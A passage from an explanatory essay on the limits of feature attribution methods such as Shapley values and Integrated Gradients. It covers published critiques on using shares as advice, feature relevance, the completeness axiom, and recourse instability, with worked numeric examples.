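The plain gradient can succeed where complete and linear methods fail. For f and g it gives 1 and -1, the correct directions. But in the Bangalore house-price test, the gradient alone ranked features worse than a random order, because that test replaced each feature's value entirely. The gradient is reliable only for changes small enough that the output doesn't change direction along the way. At x = 0.7, for example, g has a positive slope of 0.2, but raising x to 0.9 passes the peak and lowers the output from 1.12 to 1.08.

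### Trying the change

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. In the one-feature example, the user only needs to compare the outputs at 1 and 1.1. For changes in many features, she can sample inputs near the explained one and compare their outputs. Direct testing measures what the user asked about, but it can take more model evaluations than attribution. Exact Baseline Shapley values for ten features need 1,024 evaluations, and a large sample can need more.

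To predict the effect of a small change, the user must decide how large a change to consider and which other features may change with it. For instance, a higher income might come with a longer commute or a new employer. Changing one feature while keeping the others fixed may also create an impossible input, such as an electron whose transverse momentum contradicts its directional momenta.

### Shares as advice

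In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give a one-feature example against using Shapley values as advice. Their model is 2 - (x - 1)^2, where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2, so the feature's share is 2. She is already at the peak, so any change in x would lower her output, but she might conclude from the positive share that raising x further would help.

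A Shapley value doesn't show the effect of changing one feature, even when the baseline is a desirable outcome. Kumar and colleagues point out that changing the feature from its current value to the desirable one is only one of the changes that the value averages. Suppose a lender requires both a job and a guarantor, and the rejected applicant has neither. Compared with a baseline applicant who has both, Baseline Shapley gives each missing requirement a share of -0.5. The shares are the same if the lender instead accepts either one, but only then would getting a job be enough for approval. To predict that effect, the applicant needs the model's output for a hybrid input, with a job but no guarantor, which the method calculates but reports only as part of an average.

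Another of their examples is a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. They argue that when a beetle has both, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary by itself. They consider this at odds with splitting the outcome additively. But Baseline Shapley also puts the temperature first, giving it 2/3 and each mutation 1/6 if the baseline has none of the three conditions. The mutations' shares are harder to use, because removing just one mutation would have no effect.

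Kumar and colleagues also question the part of linearity that requires shares to add up when two models are added. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called this axiom "mathematically convenient" and much less innocent than the others. Without it, a method could give unused features nothing and divide the total equally among the others, even in a linear model with very different weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are as uninformative as this equal split when a model multiplies its features. If the features are independent and each averages zero, they all get the same share, however much their values differ.

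For example, if two features have the values 10 and 0.1, their product is 1, and Shapley values assign 0.5 to each. The equal shares have some justification, since increasing either value by 1 percent increases the product by 1 percent. But adding one unit to the larger value increases the product by 0.1, while adding one unit to the smaller value increases it by 10. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same equal shares, so it doesn't reflect this difference either.

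### A feature that matters but gets nothing

Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. They find the smallest sets of features that, when held fixed, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one.

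Those first examples were classifiers whose classes the calculation treated as numbers, so one could dismiss them as artificial. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, answer with models that have continuous outputs. In one example, two features range from -0.5 to 1.5. The model outputs

- x1 if x1 is at least 0.5
- x2 - 2 if both features are below 0.5
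- x2 + 1 if x1 is below 0.5 and x2 is at least 0.5.

At (1, 1) the output is 1. As long as x1 stays at 1, x2 has no effect, so only x1 is relevant.

Létoffé and colleagues treat an absent feature as uniformly distributed over its range. The average output is then 0.5 with both features absent, 1 with only x1 known, 1.5 with only x2 known and 1 with both known. Learning x1 raises the average by 0.5 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0. For x2 the changes are 1 and 0, so its share is 0.5. Yet for small changes from (1, 1), the output moves one for one with x1 and doesn't respond to x2.

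The problem remains with a single baseline. When the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is -2, Baseline Shapley attributes 1 to x1 and 2 to x2.

This model has jumps, but Létoffé and colleagues construct similar examples that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output can't change faster than some fixed rate. They also describe how to make the examples differentiable any number of times. Smoothness therefore doesn't prevent the problem, and the irrelevant feature's share can be arbitrarily large. The proofs show that such models exist but don't establish how common they are among models trained on data, so they don't justify the word "pervasively" in the title as a description of practice.

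*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that such failures come partly from counting groups of features that should be excluded. In the example from (0, 0), x2 gets its credit from the hybrid input (0, 1), where it raises the output from -2 to 2. There is reason to include that effect when explaining how the model got from -2 to 1, but it is irrelevant to what guarantees the output of 1. Avoiding hybrid inputs would not solve the problem in general, because Integrated Gradients avoids them and still can't distinguish f from g.

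### Whether completeness is worth having

A more radical objection, raised in online discussion of Integrated Gradients, is that nobody needs completeness. On this view, there is no sensible way to make the shares add up, and the slope at the baseline shouldn't affect the explanation at all. The usual answer is that without a constraint like completeness, the numbers have no natural scale and hardly count as attributions.

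Schut and colleagues defend completeness by arguing that it lets a user read a share as the amount a feature contributed to the change in output. The effects of removing the side and the height of the box lack this property, since they are 18 each and add up to twice the box's volume.

Both numbers are still correct as effects of removing one feature. The error comes from adding them, which is unnecessary for predicting the result of a removal. The importing firm does need amounts that add up, because it divides a change in expenditure between its departments to set bonuses. Completeness is therefore essential for dividing a total, but for predicting a small change it forces f and g to have the same share.

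### How far the replies go

Defenders of attribution can reply that the critics are using shares for the wrong purpose. A share of 1 for g correctly explains why the output is 1 rather than the baseline's 0. Kumar and colleagues themselves accept that Shapley values can be interpreted as this kind of explanation. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions have meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline, and distinguish attribution from the effect of intervening on a feature.

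This reply works for one feature, because the whole change must be attributed to it. With several features, it justifies the total but not any particular way of dividing it. Asking why a box has a volume of 18 rather than 0 doesn't determine whether 9 or 12 of that volume should be attributed to the side.

The reply also depends on users knowing which question they are asking. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood the SHAP software's output but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. In another study, Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct.

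A user can make the answers to the two questions more similar by moving the baseline. For g with baseline c, the share divided by the distance from c to the explained input is 1 - 2c.

| Baseline | Share | Share per unit of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | -0.08 | -0.8 |
| 0.99 | -0.0098 | -0.98 |

As the baseline approaches 1, the last column approaches the true slope of -1. This is consistent with the theorem, because the curve can no longer change direction between the baseline and the region of interest. But with one feature, attribution adds nothing, because it is the same calculation as testing the change directly.

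Schut and colleagues reply to Bilodeau and colleagues that completeness and linearity limit performance on some tasks but not on all. As evidence they cite their own method, which satisfies both axioms and scored well on deletion tests with image classifiers. Their reply is logically sound, since the theorem doesn't cover deletion tests. But a deletion test replaces pixels with baseline values, which is much the same kind of change as the shares describe, so a good score is little evidence of whether slightly brightening a pixel would raise the probability of a class. Schut and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They advise users to specify what a map of shares should show and to check that the method's properties suit that purpose, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

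### Advice that is reliable but unstable

A method built for recourse would face a different difficulty, even if it gave up completeness. Suppose a model approves anyone whose value is at least 1 or at most -1, and applicants can change their value by up to 1. An applicant at 0.1 can gain approval only by increasing the value, and one at -0.1 only by decreasing it, so a useful score must be positive at 0.1 and negative at -0.1. If the score changes continuously with the applicant's value, it must be zero somewhere in between, and an applicant there gets no advice despite being able to gain approval. If it jumps instead, two nearly identical applicants get opposite advice.

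*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes another conflict, this time between models rather than applicants. When features are strongly correlated, several models can predict equally well but rely on different features. Suppose one model depends mostly on income and another mostly on a nearly identical measure of spending. If the lender retrains and gets the other model, a ranking that is faithful to each model will change, and one that stays the same will be wrong about one of them. The lender can avoid both problems only by leaving the two features unranked. The paper calls a ranking "complete" if it covers every pair of features, which is different from shares adding up to the change in output.

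The proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a computer-checked version. For boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 - ρ^2) between the attributions of two features with correlation ρ, or about 5.3 when ρ is 0.9, but it reports that the formula needs an empirical correction. The result neither extends nor rebuts Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. Their theorem holds for a single fixed model, so an applicant who wants to know the effect of a small change can't solve the problem by making the ranking more stable.
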